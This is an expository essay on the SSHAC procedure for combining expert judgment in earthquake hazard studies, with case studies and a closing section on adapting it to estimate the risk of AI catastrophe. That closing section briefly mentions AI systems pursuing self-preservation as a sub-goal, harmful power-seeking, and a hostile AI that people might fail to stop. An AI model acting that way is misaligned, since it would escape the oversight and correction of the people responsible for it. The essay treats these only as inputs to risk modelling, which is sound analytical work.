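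To find a fractile, the analyst lists the frequencies from lowest to highest, as in the table, and adds up their weights until the total reaches that fractile. The running totals are 42%, 70%, 88% and 100%. The median is 0.0004, because the total passes 50% on the second path. The 15% fractile is 0.0001, the 85% fractile is 0.0005 and the 95% fractile is 0.002.

The arithmetic for the mean is the same as for weighted worldview branches. What differs is where the weights come from. No branch belongs to a person or a camp, and an evaluator who prefers the weak-shaking model still puts some weight on the other one. (Critics have questioned whether such weights are really probabilities.)

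A tree can also represent a link between two questions. Suppose the evaluators think the strong-shaking model is more likely to be right if earthquakes can start anywhere in the region. They could give that model a weight of 70% on the whole-region branch and leave it at 40% on the other, which would raise the mean by 28%, to 0.00062. Using the same weights on both branches assumes that the two questions are unrelated.

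### From the community's views to defensible interpretations

SSHAC's goal was easy to misread. An "informed" expert was one who had seen all of a study's data and taken part in its discussions, so the informed community was hypothetical. Many readers thought the word meant any expert in the field, and some thought the integrator was supposed to conduct a kind of poll. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), known as NUREG-2117, therefore restated the goal. Evaluators would consider all the relevant data, models and methods that the wider field had proposed. They would then build a distribution, now called the "integrated distribution" instead of the "community distribution", to represent the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations".

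The Nuclear Regulatory Commission presented this as a clearer statement of what SSHAC had always meant, but it changes the outlier example. The weight on an unusual view now depends on how well the evaluators think the evidence supports it, rather than on how many informed specialists would share it, as in 1997. If the only geologist to have dug trenches across a fault finds signs of large ancient earthquakes, her model could deserve far more than 1% of the weight, even if hardly anyone else has adopted it.

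An unsupported view now gets no weight. The 2012 guidelines warn evaluators against giving very small weights to models they consider completely unsupported just to look inclusive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213, 2018) repeats the warning and adds that such branches can have unforeseen effects on the results. In the outlier example, a weight of 1% doubled the mean.

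This answers Keith's objection to headcounts, but it gives the evaluators more power, since they can exclude a model completely. To limit that power, the 2018 guidelines require written reasons for every excluded model and for the weights on the rest. A panel of peer reviewers follows the whole study and has to confirm in a closing letter that the evaluators did their job properly.

Experience with the roles also shaped the revisions. In 2004, EPRI completed the first study that set out to follow Level 3, on ground motion in central and eastern North America. One integrator made all the assessments and asked a panel of experts for feedback. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the experts kept acting as proponents because they were neither on the evaluation team nor responsible for the result. Later Level 3 studies used larger teams whose members were jointly responsible for the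 result. This brought Level 3 closer to Level 4, and the 2012 guidelines require at least three workshops for both. The first covers the important issues and the available data, the second lets proponents debate their models, and the third gives the evaluators feedback on their draft.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 guidelines, which cover all four SSHAC levels, emphasize the risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. Evaluators who know the result of an earlier study, or how much shaking a planned reactor can withstand, may shift their estimate toward that number without noticing. The guidelines suggest dividing early results by a reference value before showing them to the evaluators. The evaluators can then see, for example, that one assumption doubles the estimated shaking without learning the estimate itself.

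It is harder to tell whether the final range is wide enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that evaluators may make their ranges too narrow if they consider only published models. It also accepts that no quantitative test can prove a range is wide enough, and observes that the procedure would be unnecessary if such a test existed. Confidence therefore has to come from how faithfully the study followed the process and from the peer reviewers' endorsement. In 1997, SSHAC had proposed a more modest test, which was that groups applying the guidance independently should get results that overlap within their broad ranges of uncertainty. Two groups could pass this test and both be wrong, but overlap still mattered because LLNL and EPRI had shown how much trouble conflicting official estimates cause.

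SSHAC hoped that a good study would stay usable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. The 2018 guidelines add a procedure for deciding when a study is out of date. A small team does a Level 1 study with the latest data, models and methods, and compares it with the existing study. If the differences matter, the owners of the existing study can revise the part that has changed, adapt a regional study to a particular site, or do a new Level 3 or 4 study.

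## Has the procedure held up where experts stayed divided?

The SSHAC procedure has brought expert teams fairly close together on questions with good data. It has done much less where data were scarce, and one national regulator rejected the result of a study run at the most demanding level. Three large applications show how much the outcomes vary:

| Study | Period | Experts on earthquake sources | Experts on shaking |
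|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 1994 to 1998 | Six teams of three | Seven individuals |
| PEGASOS, Switzerland | 2001 to 2004 | Four teams of three | Five individuals, plus four on soils |
| Central and eastern United States | 2008 to 2012 | One team of about fifteen | None |

The first two were Level 4 studies and the third was Level 3.

### Yucca Mountain

Geologists had studied the faults around Yucca Mountain for about 20 years before the experts met, but the six source teams still disagreed a good deal about the inputs. Wong and Stepp (1998), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses for Fault Displacement and Vibratory Ground Motion*, report that one team counted 11 regional faults as earthquake sources and another counted 36. Yet the highest hazard estimate among the teams was less than three times the lowest. A few nearby sources produced most of the high-frequency shaking,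 which is probably why the longer lists of faults made so little difference.

Most of the uncertainty came from the range each of the seven ground-motion experts gave for how strong the shaking would be, rather than from differences between the experts. Wong and Stepp attribute this to the shared data and the feedback the experts received. SSHAC had hoped for this result, since each expert's range now covered much of the field's disagreement.

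The source teams also estimated how far the ground might slip along faults at the site. Their results were within a factor of ten of one another where geological data were plentiful, but differed by a factor of about 1,000 where there were few or no data. The same people had attended the same workshops, so the difference must have come mainly from the evidence, and discussion can't replace missing data. The disagreement was fairly harmless in this case, because away from the two largest faults the mean slip was a millimeter or less even at a yearly frequency of 1 in 100,000.

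A more serious problem appeared at the far end of the hazard curve. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009), a review for the US Geological Survey, reports that analysts got extremely strong shaking when they extended the results to a yearly frequency of 1 in 100 million. Hazard models usually assume that the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so a rarer event is always a stronger one, whether or not rock can transmit such motion. The Department of Energy paid for a five-year research program on extreme shaking, and the department's 2008 safety report included physical limits.

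### A Swiss study and its rejected successor

PEGASOS was the first SSHAC study outside the United States. Switzerland's nuclear regulator, now called ENSI, required plant operators to do it at Level 4. According to swissnuclear (2024), the operators' association, both the regulator and the sponsor found the resulting range of uncertainty rather broad, mainly because data were lacking on the shaking from large earthquakes and on the soils under the four plants. ENSI's *PEGASOS* still gives a mainly positive assessment of the study, and the regulator used the results to order safety improvements.

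Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen nuclear plant, argued in a 2005 article in *Engineering Geology* that the procedure had let uncertainties accumulate until the estimated hazard was implausibly high for a country with Switzerland's earthquake history. He also objected that equal weights produce a political consensus among experts instead of a scientific one. Roger Musson and other scientists who had worked on PEGASOS replied that Klügel's comparison with past earthquakes was flawed.

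Past earthquakes can test only part of a hazard curve. Suppose a study puts the yearly frequency of very strong shaking at 1 in 10,000, and a critic thinks it is 1 in 100,000. The chance of a thousand years without such shaking is 90% under the study's figure and 99% under the critic's, so that record would hardly favor either. For weaker shaking, the record can be decisive. If the study expects ten episodes in a thousand years and historians find only two, the chance of two or fewer under the study's figure is about 0.3%. Klügel was therefore right to demand a comparison with the record, but even a study that passed it could be badly wrong about the rare events that matter most for reactor safety.

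The operators responded to the wide uncertainty with the PEGASOS Refinement Project, which ran from 2008 to 2013 with 25 key experts. The project collected new data and replaced old models. ENSI (2015) accepted the new work on shaking and soils but found the model of earthquake sources "deficient and not acceptable", so it also rejected the hazard results.

In one complaint, ENSI's reviewers noted that for some source zones, certain teams' ranges for the largest possible earthquake overlapped little or not at all. They took this as a breach of the procedure, because under the 1997 guidance every team was supposed to represent the same informed community. Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015), in *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*, answered on behalf of the project that this was a misunderstanding. They relied on the 2012 guidance, which asks teams for technically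 defensible interpretations and doesn't require them to agree. They added that comparing the maximum magnitudes wasn't very meaningful because the teams had drawn different zones.

Both sides could cite official guidance, since Swiss rules still named the 1997 version. But the new wording doesn't fully answer the complaint. If two teams each try to cover every defensible interpretation of the same evidence, their ranges should usually overlap, even if neither is estimating what its colleagues think. Different zone boundaries could explain some of the gaps, because including a long fault can raise a zone's maximum.

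The two sides also disagreed about a change to the Swiss earthquake catalog. The new version converted older magnitudes to a common scale with a curve instead of a straight line, which changed the estimated rates of earthquakes. ENSI's reviewers said the teams had learned too late how much this mattered. Abrahamson and Coppersmith listed meetings about the catalog from 2008 onward. The reviewers also wanted the old and new catalogs to be weighted branches of the logic tree, while the project's leaders treated the new catalog as a correction. The leaders seem right, because a dataset with known faults isn't a rival hypothesis. The conversion still has uncertainties that belong in the model, though.

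ENSI then issued its own hazard figures from a "hybrid model", which combined the project's work on shaking and soils with earthquake sources from the Swiss Seismological Service. It gave operators until the end of 2020 to prove, in three stages, that their plants could withstand a powerful but extremely unlikely earthquake. Two studies with many of the same leaders had taken more than a decade, and the regulator still had to assemble the final hazard figures itself.

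### One model for the eastern United States

The third study avoided the conflict between Livermore and EPRI by having only one team. The NRC, EPRI and the Department of Energy sponsored it jointly, so no sponsor had a rival result to defend. Hanks and colleagues describe the aim as a "stable and long-lived" model of earthquake sources to replace EPRI's 1986 model. The team expected to finish in two years, but the model came out in 2012.

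The model doesn't include shaking, so the spread in a plant's final hazard also depends on the ground-motion model that an analyst adds. The source uncertainties were already large. When Abrahamson and Coppersmith defended the wide ranges for maximum magnitude in Switzerland, they cited the American study as evidence that such ranges are typical of regions far from tectonic plate edges.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC told American nuclear plants to recalculate their earthquake hazard, and the eastern plants used this model. The model has therefore given regulators and operators a common starting point, which was a large part of its purpose. But with only one model, nobody can learn from a second team's answer, as people did in 1989.

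### Can many experts be worse than one?

Ellis Krinitzsky, a geologist who had spent years collecting expert estimates of earthquake shaking, thought the whole approach gave experts too much credit. In a survey described in *Earthquake Probability in Engineering*, he asked practitioners how hard the ground would shake 150 kilometers from a magnitude 7.5 earthquake at New Madrid, Missouri. Their answers ranged from 0.03g to 0.5g. The place was a real dam site in Mississippi, where the earthquakes of 1811 and 1812 had been strong enough to cause damage. Three experts answered 0.05g or less, which is about the weakest shaking a person can feel. They had used the rate at which shaking fades in the western United States, although it fades much more slowly in the East.

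Krinitzsky also described a 1975 experiment in which the organizers knew the answers. Seven experts received detailed measurements of an earth embankment and predicted how far a layer of clay had settled. Their predictions averaged 2.75 inches, but the clay had settled 0.66 inches, and two of the experts had been almost exactly right. Krinitzsky concluded that averaging can't be relied on to cancel the error from a wrong model, and may spoil a correct one.

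The same experiment also gives some support to averaging. The experts' average estimate of how much added height would make the embankment fail was 15.8 feet, closer to the true 18.7 feet than any individual's estimate. The organizers also could not have known in advance which two experts to trust about the clay. More worryingly, the experts' ranges contained the true value in only two of 14 cases across both questions.

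SSHAC's workshops would probably have caught the mistake about the western data, because someone would have asked where the numbers came from. They are less likely to catch an error that all the participants share. Krinitzsky instead proposed that one engineer or earth scientist learn the subject thoroughly, make the decisions, and use experts as reviewers. This is closer to SSHAC's Levels 1 and 2 than his tone suggests, although he rejected the probabilities.

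The National Research Council's 1997 review of SSHAC's report was more favorable. The panel liked how a facilitator led the experts' discussions, and thought that careful choice of experts and skillful facilitation could improve a hazard study. But it wasn't sure that experts could judge what the whole informed community would think about every relevant issue. The 2012 guidance partly addresses this doubt, since evaluators no longer have to estimate their colleagues' opinions.

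The panel also thought some of SSHAC's statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified, and that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as using formulas. The panel had asked SSHAC to document how it drew its lessons from earlier studies, and reported that SSHAC had not supplied the details.

### Are the weights probabilities?

Julian Bommer, one of the PEGASOS ground-motion experts, and Frank Scherbaum questioned the logic tree itself in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008). Probabilities add up to one when exactly one of the options must be true. Ground-motion models don't meet this condition, because they often share data and assumptions, and all of them may be wrong. Bommer and Scherbaum therefore regarded the weights as ratings of an expert's confidence in each model.

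The choice can change the answer a lot. Suppose an evaluator scores one model 8 out of 10 and another 4 out of 10, then rescales the scores to weights of 67% and 33%. If the models give yearly frequencies of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the mean is 1 in 2,500. But the same evaluator might also think the first model has a 95% chance of being closer to the truth. With weights of 95% and 5%, the mean is about 1 in 6,900. Weights need to do more than sum to one to be probabilities, as Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn noted in the title of a 2011 article, *Logic Tree Branch Weights and Probabilities: Summing Up to One Is Not Enough*.

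Musson replied in 2012 that the weights are probabilities if the evaluator asks how likely each model is to be the best one available. One of the models must be the best, even if none is true. This makes the weights coherent, but the best model's result may still be far from the truth, as with the AI camps.

Hanks and colleagues describe two studies that used expert judgment differently. At Yucca Mountain, the ground-motion experts estimated the shaking itself for 51 combinations of earthquake size, distance and fault type. Their distributions described a physical quantity, so the weights could be read as probabilities. In PEGASOS, the experts instead weighted published models by scientific merit. This was easier to do and explain, and the facilitator thought transparency mattered more than whether the weights were strictly probabilities.

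### The mean or a fractile

If the weights are only ratings, the mean hazard isn't a probability either, which matters because regulators often base their decisions on it. Abrahamson and Bommer argued in 2005 for using a fractile instead. A few extreme branches can dominate the mean at very low frequencies. A regulator who chooses the 85% fractile makes clear how cautious she is being.

In the earlier four-path logic tree example, the mean yearly frequency was 0.00048 and the 85% fractile was 0.0005. If the evaluators raised the highest path, which has 12% of the weight, from 0.002 to 0.02, the mean would rise more than fivefold, to 0.0026, but the 85% fractile would stay at 0.0005.

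Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied to Abrahamson and Bommer with *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, and Musson replied with *Against Fractiles*. They mainly argue that the mean is the overall probability of the event, given everything the analysts believe, so it is the number decision-makers need.

Unlike means, fractiles also can't be added across hazards. Suppose there is a 90% chance that earthquakes damage a plant at a yearly frequency of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that they do so at 1 in 1,000, and that the same is independently true of floods. The 85% fractile for each hazard is 1 in 100,000, and the two sum to 1 in 50,000. But the 85% fractile of the total is about 1 in 1,000, because there is a 19% chance that at least one hazard has the higher frequency.

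The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.208, issued in 2007 for new plants, starts from mean hazard curves instead of the medians the NRC had used before. SSHAC's treatment of outliers probably made this change easier, since it left fewer extreme curves that nobody was prepared to defend.

### An outside expert at Diablo Canyon

Peter Bird, an emeritus professor of geophysics at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks a SSHAC study badly underestimated the danger at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, sponsored the Level 3 study of local earthquake sources, completed in 2015. The company then estimated that earthquakes would damage a reactor core about once in 36,000 years. In *Opening Testimony of Dr. Peter Bird* (2024), he estimates about once in 700 years, which would mean a 2.8% chance over a 20-year license extension.

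Most of the difference comes from the faults under the plant. The study concentrated on strike-slip faults, where two blocks slide past each other horizontally. Bird argues that the crust there is also being squeezed, and that gently sloping thrust faults run under the site and slip about a millimeter a year. Shaking can be especially strong in the block above a thrust fault, which is where the plant would be. He cites the violent shaking in January 2024 on Japan's Noto Peninsula, which he considers geologically similar.

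The utility's experts, Al-Atik, Barber and colleagues (2024), responded to the public testimony in a section of *Diablo Canyon Updated Seismic Assessment* that covers the shape of the faults, their slip rates and how fast the land is rising. They updated the source model for two faults, the Hosgri and the Los Osos, and attached closure letters from two review panels. Bird says they left out his proposed changes to the shape of the faults and that none of their criticisms has merit.

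So far the official reviewers have not adopted Bird's view. The plant's Independent Safety Committee concluded in 2024 that the plant was adequately safe against earthquakes without upgrades. Bird complains that the committee relied on the utility's own peer-reviewed work and never examined his higher estimates on their merits. He also supported a petition asking the NRC to shut the plant down. After the NRC's review board gave its initial responses, he accused the board of adopting false assumptions from the utility.

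Bird had presented his models at one of the study's workshops in 2012, so he got the hearing that proponents are due under the procedure. The procedure doesn't guarantee that a proponent's model will be given any weight, and here even a small weight would matter. Giving his estimate a 2% chance of being right would double the utility's figure for core damage, and a 10% chance would raise it about sixfold. Both sides have an interest in the result, since the utility paid for the study and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, an anti-nuclear group, retained Bird. A faithful record of the process can't show whether the evaluators were right to resist his model, because that depends on the geological faults.

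### Stable, accepted or accurate?

The National Research Council described SSHAC's aim as "stable results". A stable result is one that another competent group would roughly reproduce, and an accepted result is one that regulators and critics will use, but either can be inaccurate.

There is surprisingly little direct evidence even of stability. Hanks and colleagues wrote that the guidelines offer no measure of whether a study has captured the informed community's views, and that 12 years of experience had not produced one. The only real check would be to repeat a whole study with different experts, and perhaps different facilitators, which nobody had done. Hanks and colleagues were still convinced that Level 3 and 4 studies give the best possible hazard results. They were experienced, but two of the five, Abrahamson and Coppersmith, had led expert panels for both Yucca Mountain and PEGASOS.

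A study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain came close to a repeat test of the procedure. Ten experts completed the first version in 1996, and eight made completely new assessments for an update in 2008. But the same facilitators ran both, and new magnetic surveys and drilling had changed the evidence in between, so comparing the two results can't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the data.

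A proper repeat would also be hard to staff. Hanks and colleagues counted only five or six leading American specialists in ground motion, and the same people had appeared in one major study after another for 20 years. A second panel would have to reuse them or do without them. Personalities matter too. Bommer said that replacing any one of the PEGASOS ground-motion experts with certain difficult colleagues could have completely sabotaged the process.

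Unlike Cooke's method, SSHAC studies don't score experts on questions with known answers. To show that the workshops are worth their cost, someone would have to demonstrate that they improve accuracy on such questions. For now, the most promising evidence about accuracy comes from outside the procedure. Research on extreme shaking at Yucca Mountain included fragile geological structures, such as precariously balanced rocks, that strong shaking would have destroyed. If a hazard curve implies that shaking strong enough to topple a rock occurs once every 1,000 years, a rock that has stood for 10,000 years had only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving. A few such rocks can rule out a curve even if a whole panel of experts has endorsed it.

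## Which parts of the earthquake practice can an AI risk model use?

AI researchers have borrowed a good deal from nuclear safety, but apparently not the SSHAC procedure. No proposal or trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to apply it to AI risk. They have mostly borrowed an older technique, listing the ways a plant can fail and calculating how likely each one is. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large study to break a catastrophic failure of a complex system into smaller events and combine their probabilities.

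*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed techniques from several safety-critical industries and suggested how companies such as OpenAI could use them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) then provided a working version. An assessor goes through a structured list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. She traces possible harms forward from the system and backward from the damage. She then gives each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and writes down her evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

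The bands can each cover a factor of ten, because there are no failure records to support narrower ones. Many small disagreements would then fall within a single band, but the one between the camps would not. If the bands ran from 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100%, the skeptics' 0.12% would fall in the lowest band and the concerned camp's 20% in the highest.

### Can anyone list the ways AI might fail?

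The most common doubt about applying these methods to AI is that nobody can list AI's failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues write that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor or an aircraft fails, but not the ways general-purpose AI fails in open-ended settings. Khlaaf had already listed the use of hardware safety techniques among the pitfalls of existing approaches to AI risk in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (2023).

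Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts. An AI system may also discover ways to fail that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modeling such a system to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They conclude that the old methods should be extended rather than abandoned. Jackson and colleagues call the resulting framework robust and defensible, but their assessment isn't independent, because Wisakanto is a co-author.

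This doubt is a weaker objection to SSHAC than to a list of component failures. Earthquake analysts in the eastern United States had no complete list of faults either, and some of their models let earthquakes start anywhere in a region. An AI model can similarly use a leak term to cover unlisted routes. However, a seismologist can use the region's past earthquakes to estimate how often unknown faults slip, while an AI modeler would have to guess the leak term's value.

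Budnitz and colleagues expected their principles to work for volcanoes, floods, nuclear-plant safety and climate change. The closest AI research seems to have come to applying them is ordinary expert elicitation. The SaferAI pilot by Murray and colleagues cites a Nuclear Regulatory Commission white paper on elicitation, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. Neither method requires an integrator to take responsibility for representing the whole field's views.

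### How the two problems compare

| | Earthquake hazard | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the split | At Yucca Mountain, under threefold between source teams on shaking, but about 1,000-fold on fault slip where data were scarce | About 170-fold between the 2023 camps' medians |
| Theory and data | Shared physics and earthquake catalogs | No blueprint of how AI systems work inside, and no past catastrophes |
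| Output | Yearly frequency of exceeding each level of shaking | Several definitions of catastrophe, with different deadlines |
| Model components | Earthquake sources and ground motion | No standard set for loss of control |
| Tests of parts | Recordings, historical damage, fragile rocks | Experiments on single steps, mainly in misuse |
| Regulator | Requires studies and sometimes pays for them | The EU's code calls for risk modeling but leaves the method open |
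| Experts' interests | Plant owners often fund the study | Many experts work for AI companies or for groups devoted to AI risk |

Earthquake experts have disagreed more widely than the AI camps do, so the size of the AI split is not the main obstacle to borrowing their methods. But the earthquake experts disagreed most where they had the least data, and workshops didn't close that gap. In this respect, AI catastrophe is more like the question of fault slip than the question of shaking.

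Without agreed components, the work is also harder to divide. One earthquake team can study sources while another studies ground motion, because everyone knows how the two results fit together. Cybersecurity has something similar in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Jackson and colleagues say that no equivalent exists for loss of control, and that modelers don't agree on which kind of diagram to use for each AI risk.

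Some parts of an AI risk model can be tested. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomized trials, such as those that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Suppose one camp's branch implies that 30% of novices will complete a task with AI's help, and the other's implies 12%. In a trial with 200 assisted novices, that would mean 60 successes or 24, so the result could easily rule out one of the branches. But a trial of one AI model may be out of date when the next is released, whereas a balanced rock remains good evidence for decades. Other parts of the risk model can't be tested by any trial, such as whether people would stop a hostile AI more capable than themselves.

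A regulator gives people a reason to sit through the workshops, because their work will affect a license. Touzet and colleagues found that mature industries often have mandatory risk modeling, but that for AI it is still unsettled who should build and audit the models. Without a regulator, an AI company could ignore a result it disliked. Even with a regulator, following the procedure faithfully doesn't guarantee acceptance, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns and the Swiss operators found.

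Expert independence is a problem in both fields, and the nuclear rules for it would transfer easily to AI. Under those rules, a conflict of interest doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the study should record it. No single organization should dominate an evaluation team, and peer reviewers serve as individuals instead of representing their employers.

For AI, these rules would have to cover career and community ties as well as funding. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued that safety researchers have a lot invested in being right, because they would then be among the most important people in history. The same reader thought the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates. Employees of AI companies have a financial interest in low estimates. These incentives are a reason for disclosure,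 but they don't show whose arguments are wrong.

### Can a member of one camp evaluate both?

SSHAC's evaluators have to stop arguing for their own theories. In its 2018 guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects them to criticize even models they built themselves. If a team member can't or won't stop favoring one side, the team's leader has to arrange for that person's removal.

The 2023 participants had at least some of the necessary skill. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each camp summarized the other's arguments well, although one reader noticed an omission. Budnitz and colleagues recommend a workshop rule that relies on the same skill. Under this rule, listeners haven't fully understood an argument until they can explain it back to the person who made it.

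Explaining an argument is much easier than giving it weight. Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% has to weigh a model that estimates it at 20%. Even if she thinks the risk is zero under every other model, she can't consistently give this one a weight above 0.6%, because 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. If she gives it 5%, her estimate rises to at least 1%, about eight times what it was. A weight of 0.6% may be her honest conclusion, but the integrator would find it hard to distinguish from a token weight on a model she had already dismissed.

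Concerned participants can give the rival model more weight than skeptics can without changing their overall estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 20% can give the skeptics' model half the weight if she thinks the risk is about 40% when that model is wrong. If an organizer excluded everyone unwilling to give the rival model substantial weight, the panel would therefore lose more skeptics than concerned participants, and its estimate would probably rise before anyone had discussed the evidence.

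The easiest people to recruit would be those near the boundary between the camps, such as the skeptic who ended the 2023 study at 2% and the concerned participant who ended at 2.4%. A panel of such people might work well together, but most members of both camps would then take part only as proponents. The organizers should at least publish the initial estimates of everyone they considered, so readers can see how the screening changed the panel.

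### Who is the informed community?

SSHAC's 1997 guidance is to represent what a field's informed experts would think, and for AI that depends on which field is chosen. Field asked machine-learning academics, industry engineers and safety researchers whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers averaged 1.57, the academics 3.27 and the engineers 3.57. The overall average was 3.13, slightly towards agreement, because about two thirds of the respondents were academics. Weighting the three groups equally would lower it to 2.80, slightly towards disagreement. Only about ten safety researchers answered, so the exact figures mean little, but the average could clearly fall on either side of neutral depending on how many people from each group are counted.

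There is also a case for representing economists, who study how quickly firms adopt new technology, and security professionals, who study attackers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people. Forecasters sometimes give higher probabilities than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave 62%.

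Restricting the count to informed people doesn't settle the matter, because experts could disagree about who is informed. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, and it is central to many arguments for concern about AI. A safety researcher could reasonably say that these respondents aren't informed. But the safety researchers knew less than the other respondents about some of the harder machine-learning concepts, so an engineer could say the same of them.

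SSHAC's solution was to inform everyone in the workshops. This would help with unfamiliar concepts, but the 2023 participants spent eight weeks informing one another and the camps still disagreed. The later guidance is easier to use because it is based on which interpretations are defensible rather than how many people hold them. An AI study could then choose evaluators for their knowledge of the subject, without first deciding how to weight economists against safety researchers.

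### Would "technically defensible" exclude a camp?

Each camp could argue that the other's estimate isn't defensible. A skeptic might say that a chain of theoretical steps without data can't support an estimate of 20%. A concerned evaluator might answer that the slow pace of past change can't support an estimate of 0.12% for something without precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of common biases wouldn't settle the dispute. One bias on the list is overestimating an event's likelihood because there is a good story about it, which skeptics could say of the concerned camp. Another is anchoring, and the Forecasting Research Institute described the skeptics as somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world changes slowly.

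*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises an objection that would exclude both camps' estimates. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but AI catastrophe has no comparable set of past cases. If evaluators required such a set, the skeptics' low number would be no more defensible than the concerned camp's high one. Their study would then have to end without a probability, and the organizers should allow for that result.

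A looser standard would probably keep both camps and exclude only the extremes. Field's paper cites one researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and another who considers it effectively zero. Such confidence would be hard to defend before a mixed panel.

It matters a great deal who decides which models to exclude, because excluding a camp's model has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. One safeguard, which goes beyond the nuclear guidance, would be to exclude a model only if evaluators who started on each side of the dispute agree. This would let some weak models through, but it would stop a majority from settling the dispute by excluding the other camp's model. Evaluators could still give a weak model a low weight if they thought it had some support.

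### Finding an integrator

Both camps must respect an integrator enough to accept her account of what they believe. In the 2023 study, one highly informative question for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk, which suggests that people listen closely to those they already trust. A well-known AI researcher would probably have only one camp's trust at the start.

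SSHAC's structure offers a way around this, because the leader of a Level 4 study guides the evaluators but doesn't evaluate the models herself. The leader could be someone who has run earthquake or volcano studies and has no reputation in AI to protect. She would need two deputies who know the subject, one nominated by each camp and acceptable to the other. If the camps couldn't agree on anyone, it would be useful for the sponsors to learn that before spending much money.

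The leader's employer also matters. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought an organization shouldn't provide services to AI developers and later audit them. They also discussed a permanent body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to combine different groups' models, but noted that the need for consensus has exposed the IPCC to political pressure. SSHAC doesn't require consensus about the science, which would be an advantage here.

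### A sketch of one study

Suppose the study estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, using the 2023 definition. It might have these roles:

| Role | Who would fill it |
|---|---|
| Sponsors | A government AI institute and several AI companies, jointly |
| Integrators | A leader from hazard studies and two AI specialists |
| Evaluators | Nine people, of whom three lean toward each camp and three toward neither |
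| Proponents | Committed members of both camps |
| Resource experts | People who test AI systems, run trials or track incidents |
| Peer reviewers | Four people, two of them from outside AI |

The sponsors would pay for the study but have no say in its conclusions. Between them, the nine evaluators would need to know machine learning, security, biology, economics and forecasting.

At the first workshop, the participants would fix the definitions and collect the evidence that each camp cares about. The concerned camp cared mainly about progress in alignment research, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. At the second workshop, proponents would defend their models, and evaluators would have to explain each argument back to them before criticizing it. At the third, the evaluators would see what their draft weights imply and defend those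 weights to the peer reviewers.

The branches could follow the four sources of disagreement that the Forecasting Research Institute identified. Three match the disputed steps in the four-step model: whether AI acquires dangerous goals, whether society responds well enough, and whether killing everyone stays difficult. The fourth is how soon AI far surpasses people at everything. It affects the other three because a slow transition leaves more time to notice problems and respond. Evaluators should therefore consider it first and let their weights for the other three depend on it.

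For each step, the integrators would ask every evaluator which probabilities a competent person could defend after hearing all the evidence, and how likely each is to be the closest to the truth. They would also ask how strong the evidence is that the step will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. CSET recommends asking these two questions separately because doing so makes analysts confront the sources of their uncertainty. An evaluator who finds little evidence either way could then say so, instead of giving only a probability near 50%, which would hide the lack of evidence.

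To see what the study might publish, take the earlier invented numbers. Powerful AI arrives with a probability of 89%, and each of the three disputed steps has a probability of either 61% or 11%. Suppose the evaluators together put 40% on the higher value at every step. The result still depends on how closely they think the steps are linked:

| | Steps unrelated | Steps partly linked | One camp right throughout |
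|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.7% | 5.8% | 8.2% |
| Median | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| 85% fractile | 3.6% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle column, the weight on the higher value at the next step is 80% if the higher value is right at the current step and 13% if the lower value is right. The overall weight on the higher value is 40% at every step in all three columns, yet the mean triples from left to right. The evaluators would therefore have to discuss how the facts at different steps are linked as carefully as they discuss the steps themselves.

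The study should also publish each evaluator's weights before and after the workshops, the reasons for excluding any model, and each camp's unweighted results. If evaluators who leaned toward opposite camps still differed by a factor of a hundred after the workshops, readers would see that the panel was still divided.

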